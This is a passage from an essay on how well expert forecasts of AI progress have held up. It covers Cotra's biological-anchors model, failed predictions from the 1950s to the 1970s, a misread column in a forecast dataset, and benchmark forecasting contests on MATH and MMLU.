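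The team wanted this brain to control a robot kitten. Bashor reported in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (1999) that de Garis expected to see the kitten playing on a laboratory floor within a couple of years, and would count it a success if it amused an average person for half an hour. Having room for 40 million neurons was only a first step toward that ability, because de Garis still had to decide what some 32,000 separate circuits should do and how to connect them. He planned to begin that year with one circuit, then try 10, then 50. In March 1999 the kitten existed only as a simulation. The team had bred circuits for movements such as walking and stretching, but only in a simplified version of the kitten made of blocks.

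Two years later, *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) described a brain of 75 million neurons. De Garis later rounded this up to nearly 100 million, which would have matched Martin's number. Four of the machines existed worldwide. De Garis said he had seen his own machine work for only about a month, in a message that Broderick passed on in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002). It had tripped the building's power supply, then a colleague had switched it off remotely in a dispute over payment, and finally the company that owned it had gone bankrupt.

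If de Garis's account is right, the project's end doesn't show that 75 million simple neurons couldn't control a robot kitten. But he had hardware of nearly the size Martin forecast, several years before the forecast date, and he still had to do most of the work of giving it an ability.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted instead to simulate a human brain in enough detail to help explain and treat mental disorders. He was making the case for the project in 2009, according to Marketplace's *After a decade, the EU draws the curtains*. The European Commission launched the Human Brain Project in 2013. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram claimed that it would be able to simulate the brain at the level of cells within a decade, but many neuroscientists doubted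 this.

As the doubters expected, the project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. It had received €607 million of the €1 billion its funders had promised. EBRAINS, the organisation that carries on the project's work, published an *Independent expert report* that lists what outside experts thought the project had achieved, including digital atlases of the brain, simulation software and advances in brain-inspired computing. These are useful, but they aren't what Markram forecast. The related Blue Brain Project had been running since 2005, and in 2024 its researchers were aiming to finish a model of a mouse brain, according to the project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*.

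More money and faster computers might have brought Markram closer to simulating a brain, but size isn't the only obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists had mapped the connections between them by the mid-1980s, long before anyone could simulate the worm's nervous system. The map showed which neurons were connected, but not how strongly each connection acted or whether it made the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Any computer of the time had room for 300 artificial neurons, but programmers didn't know how to set the connections between them.

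### Computing power did turn out to matter

McCarthy may still have been wrong that the computers of the 1970s were good enough. Moravec had noticed that AI tended to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. For example, programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 million instructions a second. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed when computers passed 100 million.

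Later progress gave his view much more support. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) points out that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them with far more computing power. Researchers had also found scaling laws, regular relationships between the computing power used in training and performance.

These laws use the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs during training. This total depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data the model learns from, neither of which a count of neurons measures.

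Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this quantity to build a much more careful version of Moravec's argument. She wanted to know when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she released her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

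Cotra didn't know how much computation was necessary, so she took several quantities from biology that might be comparable to the training of an AI system. She called these biological anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
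| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were much too low. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A short horizon is about a second to 17 minutes, a medium one is up to 12 days, and a long one is up to 32 years. Someone training a system to finish a sentence gets feedback quickly, but might have to wait years for it when training a system to run a company.

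The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, or about 43 doublings. Cotra assumed that, after 2025, spending on training would double every two years, the price of computation would halve about every two and a half, and better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three. Together these give about 1.3 doublings a year. Even at that pace, 43 doublings take 33 years, and she also assumed that spending and prices would eventually level off. Her final probabilities were therefore spread out, at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

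### What the anchors look like in 2026

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that one of her forecasts from that January already looked too cautious by early March. Scott Alexander looked back at her model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He concluded that she had been right about the hard part, because progress since 2020 had come largely from computing power and her estimates of spending and prices had been close.

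Her main mistake was underestimating how quickly methods would improve. She expected better methods to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 3. With hardware and spending included, effective computing power grew by a factor of 3.6 a year in the model, while the actual factor was 10.7.

A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate of training compute matters, even when the estimate of the brain stays the same. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is about 300 billion times higher. If training compute grows 3.6 times a year from 2020, it reaches the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. If it grows 10.7 times a year, it takes about 11 years and gets there in 2031.

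Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it would be a broader and less well-defined goal than recognising images. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have helped only a little, since it amounts to a 1.7-fold improvement a year. According to Alexander, later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had become an easy task.

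*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from February 2026, disputes that Cotra got the hard part right. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation the AI would need, and that averaging several guesses doesn't help if none of them has much to do with the answer. Multiplying rough guesses works only when each is roughly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five. The evolutionary anchor comes mostly from an estimate of the computation done by nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*. The reply argues that their nervous systems have no bearing on how humans evolved, and that readers should therefore doubt the other numbers the method produced.

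Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. That is a good defence of the date, but it doesn't show that the plausible anchor is right. Nobody can check that yet, because nobody knows how much computation transformative AI requires. Researchers can measure the growth rates, however, and the model clearly got those wrong.

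Another argument in the reply is that Alexander understates the importance of test-time compute, the computation a trained model does while answering a question. More of it can improve answers without further training, so a forecast of training computation may miss some progress. Alexander thinks the effect is probably too small to explain much of Cotra's error, because her model covers so many orders of magnitude.

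It is harder to tell whether Cotra was overconfident than whether her median was late. She gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, so its arrival by then would, on its own, be weak evidence that she was overconfident. Alexander quotes a better criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who argued that the model understated the uncertainty because it treated important inputs, including the rate at which methods improve, as single numbers. Cotra allowed the computation needed to vary by many orders of magnitude, but gave no comparable range for the rate of improvement. In the simplified calculation, changing only the improvement in methods from 1.3 to 3 times a year moves the date from 2041 to about 2033.

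## How have experts' dates for AI turned out since the 1950s?

Cotra put most of her probability on dates that are still in the future, so nobody will be able to score her forecast for a long time. But the dates in many forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s have passed. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of several of them for the Open Philanthropy Project, the foundation where Cotra later worked. He wanted to know whether the history supported the argument that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well.

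### The founders' forecasts

The people who started the field made some of the earliest forecasts. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1955) asked for ten men to study artificial intelligence for two months in the summer of 1956. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Herbert Simon had first presented at a banquet in Pittsburgh in November 1957. Three of the four are below, along with later forecasts, quoted by Muehlhauser, from Simon, the mathematician I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky.

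| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1955 | "A significant advance" on at least one of several problems | End of summer 1956 | Too vague to score |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed |
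| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", or roughly 1992 to 1997 | Missed |
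| Good, 1970 | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |

McCarthy and his colleagues promised very little in writing. They listed four goals, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves, and thought that a well-chosen group could make real progress on at least one of them in a summer. McCarthy evidently hoped for more. According to a history by Nils Nilsson, cited by Muehlhauser, McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

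Simon and Newell's forecasts are easier to check, and they gave reasons for them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the talk in which Simon presented them. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and another, by Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw, could prove mathematical theorems. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, one machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". He then predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. His only qualification was that the rules might bar it from competing.

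Simon's use of "will" when the evidence supported only "might" is a better sign of overconfidence than the failure of his prediction. He gave no probabilities, so readers can't test his calibration, but he knew he was extrapolating from a handful of programs, some of which could barely play chess.

The other three forecasts are hard to score. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison relayed OpenAI's claim that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI, nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. If the claim holds up and the results count as important, computers have certainly fulfilled Simon and Newell's theorem forecast, about 59 years late. Earlier programs may have fulfilled it sooner, depending on how important a theorem has to be and how much help people may give. A "competent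 judge" had already told Simon that the Illinois computer's music was aesthetically interesting, so the music forecast depended on how many critics had to agree and how strongly they had to praise the work. The fourth forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Simon and Newell presumably meant statements about programs, since almost any psychological theory is a qualitative statement of some kind.

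Simon's 1960 forecast of what machines could do by 1980 was almost as bold as it looks, though Muehlhauser thinks people read too much into it. Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, which makes Muehlhauser doubt that he meant machines with general human abilities. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, just as a country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still have a comparative advantage in the goods where it is least far behind. Simon explicitly separated what machines would be capable of "technologically" from what people would do "economically", so the context mainly makes his forecast about jobs sound more modest.

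Minsky expressed more certainty than the others. In 1967 he wrote "I am convinced" that few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines within a generation. In 1961 he had said only that machines "may" surpass people within his lifetime. He had also thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

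### Good's ranges

Good is the only one of these forecasters who gave ranges, so his forecasts come closest to a test of overprecision. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if people built the machine within the next hundred years, which he thought was more likely than not.

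How bad the miss was depends heavily on the condition. Suppose Good was 60% sure the machine would come within a century, and 90% sure that if it did, it would come within his range. Then the range had an overall chance of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and he should have expected to miss almost half the time. He never stated either figure, so nobody can say whether he was that cautious.

In 1962, I. J. Good named 1978 as the year when machines would take over the hardest problems in science, after people had built one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He put the cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Although his cost range spanned a factor of 100, he gave the date as a single year. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years.

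In the eleven years after his first forecast, his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, five years past the end of his original range. A range is supposed to leave room for what the forecaster might learn later, so the first one was probably too narrow. The evidence is weaker because his second forecast was for a machine that far surpasses every human, which is more demanding than the useful artificial brain in his first.

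### Samuel marks his own work

Arthur Samuel, an engineer who joined IBM in 1949, wrote a checkers program that was one of the first programs to learn from experience. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) reviewed forecasts for 1984 that he had made about twenty years earlier. This is a better test than any single quotation because he had forecast several things at once and reported both hits and misses, although he chose which ones to discuss.

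His hardware forecasts were excellent. He had imagined computers 100 to 1,000 times as fast, a hundredth of the size and much cheaper. By 1983, he was about right on speed and size, and prices had fallen by a factor of about 1,000. He had also expected small personal computers to become widespread and to serve as terminals for large central databases.

He had expected computers to learn from experience and converse freely with their users by 1984, but in 1983 he said his AI predictions were "nearly as far from realization today as they were in 1963". He still thought he had correctly identified the two most basic problems in the field, but said he had been "completely wrong" to believe that researchers would solve them in twenty years. Researchers had done more good work on AI than he had thought possible, so lack of effort couldn't explain the failure.

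The same person made both sets of forecasts for the same deadline, so if he had simply been optimistic about computers, his hardware forecasts should have been too early as well. In 1963, engineers already knew how to make computers faster and smaller, and he had to judge how far they would get, but nobody knew how to make a computer hold a conversation.

One of his examples was automatic translation over the telephone, with only a slight delay for differences in word order. He wrote in 1983 that the computers of the time could do this "if we only knew how". He was probably still too optimistic, since the computers that now translate speech are far more powerful.

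Samuel ended with forecasts for 2000, and he had clearly learned from the exercise. He confidently described a pocket computer that would communicate by radio and double as a telephone, and a home computer with at least ten million bytes of memory that people would leave on all day to receive messages. He had once expected advanced countries to keep only a few libraries as museums, but he was now "less sanguine" because he had noticed that he found printed books comforting. He said he was "much less sure" about the state of AI research in 2000 and left that prediction to his audience.

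Samuel had been wrong before, too. In the late 1940s, he and his colleagues at the University of Illinois needed publicity to raise money for a computer, and the world checkers championship was coming to a nearby town the following spring. Samuel thought they could build a machine in a few months while he wrote a program for it that would beat the new champion, an idea he described as naive in 1983. When he left for IBM, he had "a checker program of sorts", but the computer was still far from finished.

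### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions became so influential because a few famous researchers' forecasts can't show how experts in general have done. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the future of AI, searched the literature for predictions going back to 1950. They found 95 timeline predictions, and Armstrong assigned a single date to each.

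He used the midpoint of any range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median forecast of a group of experts. If someone had forecast only a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged, since the database had roughly equal numbers of each. For a phrase like "within thirty years", he had to decide from the passage whether the forecaster meant a range or an end date.

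The date assigned to a prediction can depend heavily on how its wording is interpreted. If someone wrote in 1980 that AI would arrive "within forty years", treating the phrase as an end date gives 2020, while taking the midpoint of the range gives 2000.

The best-known result was a cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala counted 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, between 16 and 25 years ahead. Seven forecasters gave dates after 2100. The midpoint rule may explain some of the cluster, but it is hard to say how much without rereading the original passages.

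AI Impacts found weak evidence that forecasters tend to say AI is about twenty years away, and little evidence that this tendency came from a bias. People often joke that AI is always twenty years away, and suspect that forecasters choose the number because it is close enough to be exciting but far enough away to be safe. The cluster of forecasts around twenty years is consistent with this suspicion, but any set of forecasts has to be densest somewhere.

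Armstrong and Sotala also compared the fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 with the rest, and the distributions of waiting times looked much alike. They inferred that newer forecasters could well be making the same mistakes. The similarity is weak evidence that forecasters' methods hadn't improved, because there were so few failed predictions and they couldn't include long forecasts from recent decades. A 1990 prediction that AI would take fifty years, for example, couldn't have failed by 2012.

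### The misread column

The paper's claim that experts forecast no differently from anyone else was based on the column that Grace showed had been misread. Her main clue was that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts.

The dataset had eight columns about how each person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The last label appeared to cover both experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It was applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matched the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala agreed that someone must have mistaken the column for a list of experts.

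Because of the mistake, AI researchers counted as experts if they simply stated a date and as non-experts if they argued from a model. Grace found five people, including Good and Moravec, who appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. Their predictions made up a little over a tenth of the data. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

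In the original comparison, forecasters who gave reasons predicted similar dates to those who didn't, but some forecasters in each group belonged in the other. Grace thought the groups were too muddled to support much of a conclusion about whether giving reasons makes a difference. The same person also often gave about the same date whether or not he explained it.

The error doesn't affect the figures that don't depend on the labels. The dates still differ by many decades, and 34 of the 95 fall 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Armstrong replaced the comparison by sorting the forecasters into four groups. One group, the AGI researchers, works specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the broad abilities of people.

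| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to give a date 10 to 25 years ahead. The other AI researchers also favoured that period somewhat. About 27% of their predictions fell in it, compared with about 15% if they had spread their dates within 75 years evenly.

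The corrected data don't show whether expertise improves forecasts. AGI researchers and their colleagues may disagree because one group knows more, or because one attracts people who already expect AI soon. AI Impacts guessed that selecting optimistic people moves a group's median date about two decades earlier, and that using voluntary statements instead of surveys moves it by less than another decade. Effects of that size could explain much of the difference between the two groups.

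The forecasters also came from a few social circles. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had mostly met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but his total leaves only 19.) People connected with the Singularity Institute had organised the search for forecasts, and the institute's website had published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers who knew more machine-learning researchers would have found different forecasts.

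### What less famous researchers expected

A survey avoids some of these problems because it includes people who would never have published a date on their own. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows.

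| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

About 18 of the 67 therefore expected human-level AI to take no longer than Simon had estimated in 1960. Minsky and Good were on the optimistic side of their profession, but many of their colleagues shared their optimism. If answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the typical respondent expected human-level AI in about 2014.

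The first group's forecasts had proved wrong by 1992, and few people would say that computers had reached the level of an adult human by 2022, the middle group's deadline. Nearly six in ten respondents were therefore too early. The other 42% did better, but their answer was easier to get right because "more than 50 years" covers every date after 2022.

Nobody appears to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so the survey shows that many ordinary researchers were too optimistic but not that they were too sure.

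Michie's 1972 survey also came rather late to capture what experts expected in the field's founding years. In 1966 a US government advisory committee had reported that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Some of the people Michie surveyed had probably been more hopeful ten years earlier.

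### Do we remember these forecasts because they failed?

Judging experts by a collection of their embarrassing quotations will make their record look bad. Muehlhauser noticed that the vast majority of early AI publications don't estimate when human-level AI would arrive. He thought researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took part in the Dartmouth workshop and was much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages well might require a different type of computer, in which components work in groups and no single part has an easily described job. Two years later he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons within "the next decade or two", because researchers could simulate a few thousand neurons at best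 and wouldn't know how to connect ten billion if they had them. He also thought that first-rate translation would require some notion of meaning and might take a long time. His views were reasonable and mostly right, but they rarely appear in lists of famous AI predictions.

Outsiders could resist the optimism too. At the same 1961 discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky then said he would bet on the IBM 704 reading printed letters faster than a person, if somebody programmed it properly. He set no deadline, so he could never have lost the bet. Pierce, who had opened by admitting he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

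People sometimes exaggerate old forecasts when repeating them, as well as choosing the worst ones. The most extreme quotation from the period comes from a 1970 Life magazine article by Darrach, the journalist listed as an expert in Armstrong and Sotala's data. He quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of his quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald", which is another reason to doubt his accuracy.

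Minsky later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Such a wide range would hardly have been overconfident. But his recollection may be too kind, since the earliest version Muehlhauser could find from McCarthy dates from 1977, after the early hopes had faded, and Minsky's own book contains his firm statement of 1967.

Even careful researchers exaggerate other people's failures. In *AI: great expectations*, Brooks (1988) warned against the new enthusiasm for neural networks by recalling the previous one. He wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he identified the professor as Bernard Widrow, who later directed the DARPA study and warned against hype.

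Widrow's paper was much less specific. He planned to connect about 1,500 adjustable weights to a computer within the next year, and hoped to develop a machine that people would teach "with the language of men" instead of programming it. Brooks had inferred that the language was English and that the small machine planned for the next year would understand it. He admitted overstating Widrow's claim, but still thought it wildly optimistic because conversation eventually required more than a billion times as many weights.

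The verdict on a forecast can change with time. In a 1988 column, Brooks cited Edmund Berkeley's 1949 vision of machines that act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists as an example of expectations that hadn't worked out. By 2025 he accepted that the first two existed, but he didn't give Berkeley much credit, because Berkeley couldn't really have known from the speed of multiplication in 1949 whether or when they would arrive.

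Even carefully quoted forecasts are subject to a subtler selection effect. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of its arrival whose date has passed must be wrong. All fifteen expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data had failed, and they would have failed even if the other eighty forecasters had been perfectly accurate. Michie's survey gives a fairer rate because everyone answered at the same time and the people who expected a long wait stay in the count. Forecasts of narrower abilities, such as Simon and Newell's on chess and Samuel's on conversation, are also useful because they failed when they could have come true on time.

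### One wave of optimism or several?

Muehlhauser thinks most of the hype about human-level AI came between 1956 and about 1973, and that researchers had learned to be careful after that. He found only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. If he is right, the history lacks the pattern of repeated failed promises that would be a strong reason to discount new ones.

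The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One such program, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Many people expected too much of these systems, but they usually hoped for a profitable product rather than a machine as intelligent as a person. At a panel in 1984, near the peak of the boom, experienced researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn of what might follow if expectations weren't met.

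The founders' failed forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several of these men knew one another, relied on the same few programs, and believed that a machine that could play great chess would have captured the essence of human thought.

Muehlhauser also asked himself whether he would have believed them at the time. He guessed that he might well have if he had studied the subject for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser found largely correct. He admits that he can't know how persuasive the critique would have seemed without fifty years of hindsight.

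## Have experts also been too sure that AI would advance slowly?

Kassan, who mocked Martin's forecast in 2006, was very confident himself. He called the search for artificial intelligence a "futile quest" in his subtitle and its goal a mirage in his last sentence. He had plenty of evidence that optimists had been wrong. Douglas Lenat, for example, had worked since 1984 on CYC, a program his team filled with facts about the world by typing them in, and had said it would have a human breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. A year after that deadline, CYC's website still carried his claim to be on "the threshold of success". But Lenat's failure shows only that he was too hopeful about one method, which is not enough to support Kassan's view that every method was hopeless.

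### Kassan's claims twenty years later

Kassan called natural language "thus far an insurmountable barrier" for AI. That was a fair description in 2006, but he also gave a reason to think the barrier would last. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." "They" means the group here, but it would mean the committee if "advocated" were changed to "feared". Kassan argued that a program would have to understand the sentence before it could work out the grammar, but would also need the grammar to understand the sentence.

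That argument has failed, since language models now handle such sentences routinely. Kassan was right that a program would need some knowledge of committees and protests, but he didn't foresee that it could get that knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone typing it in as Lenat's team did.

He also claimed that even with unlimited computing power and storage, "we wouldn't know what to do with it". That now looks wrong too, because researchers later used much of the added computing power to run methods they already had.

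Kassan's boldest claim, and the only one to which he attached something like a probability, was that a project to simulate the human cortex had "effectively zero" chance of success. He assumed that the cortex has a thousand trillion connections and that each would need one line of code. The program would then be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines. He based his estimate on how often big software projects fail, which an endnote puts at about two in three for a project of 12.5 million lines.

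Nobody has simulated a human cortex in that detail, so Kassan's claim hasn't been disproved. But by the same reasoning, a network of roughly GPT-3's size would also be practically impossible, and people have built one. Such a network has about 173 billion connections. If each took one line of code, the program would be about 4,300 times as long as Windows.

Kassan's mistake was to count data as if programmers had to write it. He admitted that the program might be simple, with all the complexity in the numbers that describe the connections, but he called this distinction unimportant. It turned out to matter a great deal, because the computer sets those numbers itself, so a fairly short program can train a very large network.

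He was more accurate about testing. A grid of 8 × 8 inputs, each either on or off, has 2⁶⁴ possible settings, or about 18 billion billion. Nobody could check a network's response to all of them, and today's networks accept far more possible inputs, so engineers still can't test them exhaustively.

Kassan's claim that the whole quest is futile is harder to score, because people can only ever prove a forecast of "never" wrong. He supported it by comparing AI with aviation, which had produced jets and airlines within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. The comparison is unfair because he counted aviation's years from a working aircraft but AI's from a research proposal. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799, and a sceptic counting from then could have called flight futile for a century.

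*Overconfident Pessimism* quotes a 1908 speech in which Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901, two years before their first powered flight, that man would not fly for fifty years.

### Dreyfus, chess and Go

Kassan also argued that only beginners follow explicit rules, while experts respond to patterns they recognise. Hubert Dreyfus, who had made this argument famous, wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people see what matters in a situation without working through a list of possibilities. So he expected programs made of explicit rules to do well on small, tidy problems and then stall.

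This was a good forecast for rule-based AI. Brooks wrote in 1988 that expert systems were "extremely brittle" in situations outside the narrow range their rules covered, and that broadening the rules had proved frustratingly difficult.

Dreyfus mistook the limits of one kind of program for the limits of computers. Neural networks later learned to recognise faces and write prose without anyone stating the rules. That supports his account of human skill but undermines the claim in the title of his book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

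Chess is a more complicated case. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to one from MIT. His critics were pleased, but he had been describing the programs of the time and hadn't predicted when they would improve. Deep Blue eventually beat Kasparov by examining enormous numbers of positions, which grandmasters don't do. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but a machine could win without playing that way.

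After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics often turned to the board game Go. It has far more possible moves than chess, and strong players rely heavily on feel. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

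Hut and Coulom were both too pessimistic, but neither was clearly overconfident. Hut said "may", Coulom hedged too, and neither gave a range. Anyone can also pick out pessimistic predictions that turned out to be wrong, just as Kassan and others picked out optimistic ones.

### Steinhardt's contest

Forecasting contests avoid most of these problems. Everyone answers the same questions with a probability or a range, and the questions are settled within a few years. Recent contests about AI have mostly used benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare systems.

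In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a website where people win money for accurate predictions. He asked for the best score any system would have achieved by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exams from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether computers could recognise actions in videos and whether they could recognise images that someone had subtly altered to fool them.

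| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Forecasters didn't expect a score above 50% on the MATH benchmark until 2025. Steinhardt, whose group created the benchmark, thought even that was surprisingly fast. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), he described the actual progress as "much faster than predicted".

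If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would miss two or more of four 90% ranges only about one time in twenty. But better language models raised the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses partly reflect one mistake about language models.

The size of the forecasting error on MATH also depended on timing. On the day of the deadline, Google announced a model called Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. A day earlier, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Still, a good forecast range should have left room for a jump like this. Scores on LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

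Flaws in the contest might explain the narrow ranges. Hypermind's software limited the width of some ranges, and the average prize was only about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Its members could choose any range, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by that year.

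In the second year Steinhardt entered forecasts of his own. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the record in June 2023 was 69.6% on MATH, a little below his median, and 86.4% on MMLU, a little above it. Both were well inside his ranges. Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' forecasts, did slightly better than he did, based on the forecast it showed on the day he made his. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Over the two years, three of the six outcomes Steinhardt reported fell outside the Hypermind group's ranges, when a calibrated group would expect fewer than one.

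Metaculus users later became too optimistic about MATH. On the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, their median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%, and they put half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The actual result was 69.6%, just below that range. This was a small miss, since even well-calibrated forecasters should expect half of all outcomes to fall outside such a range.

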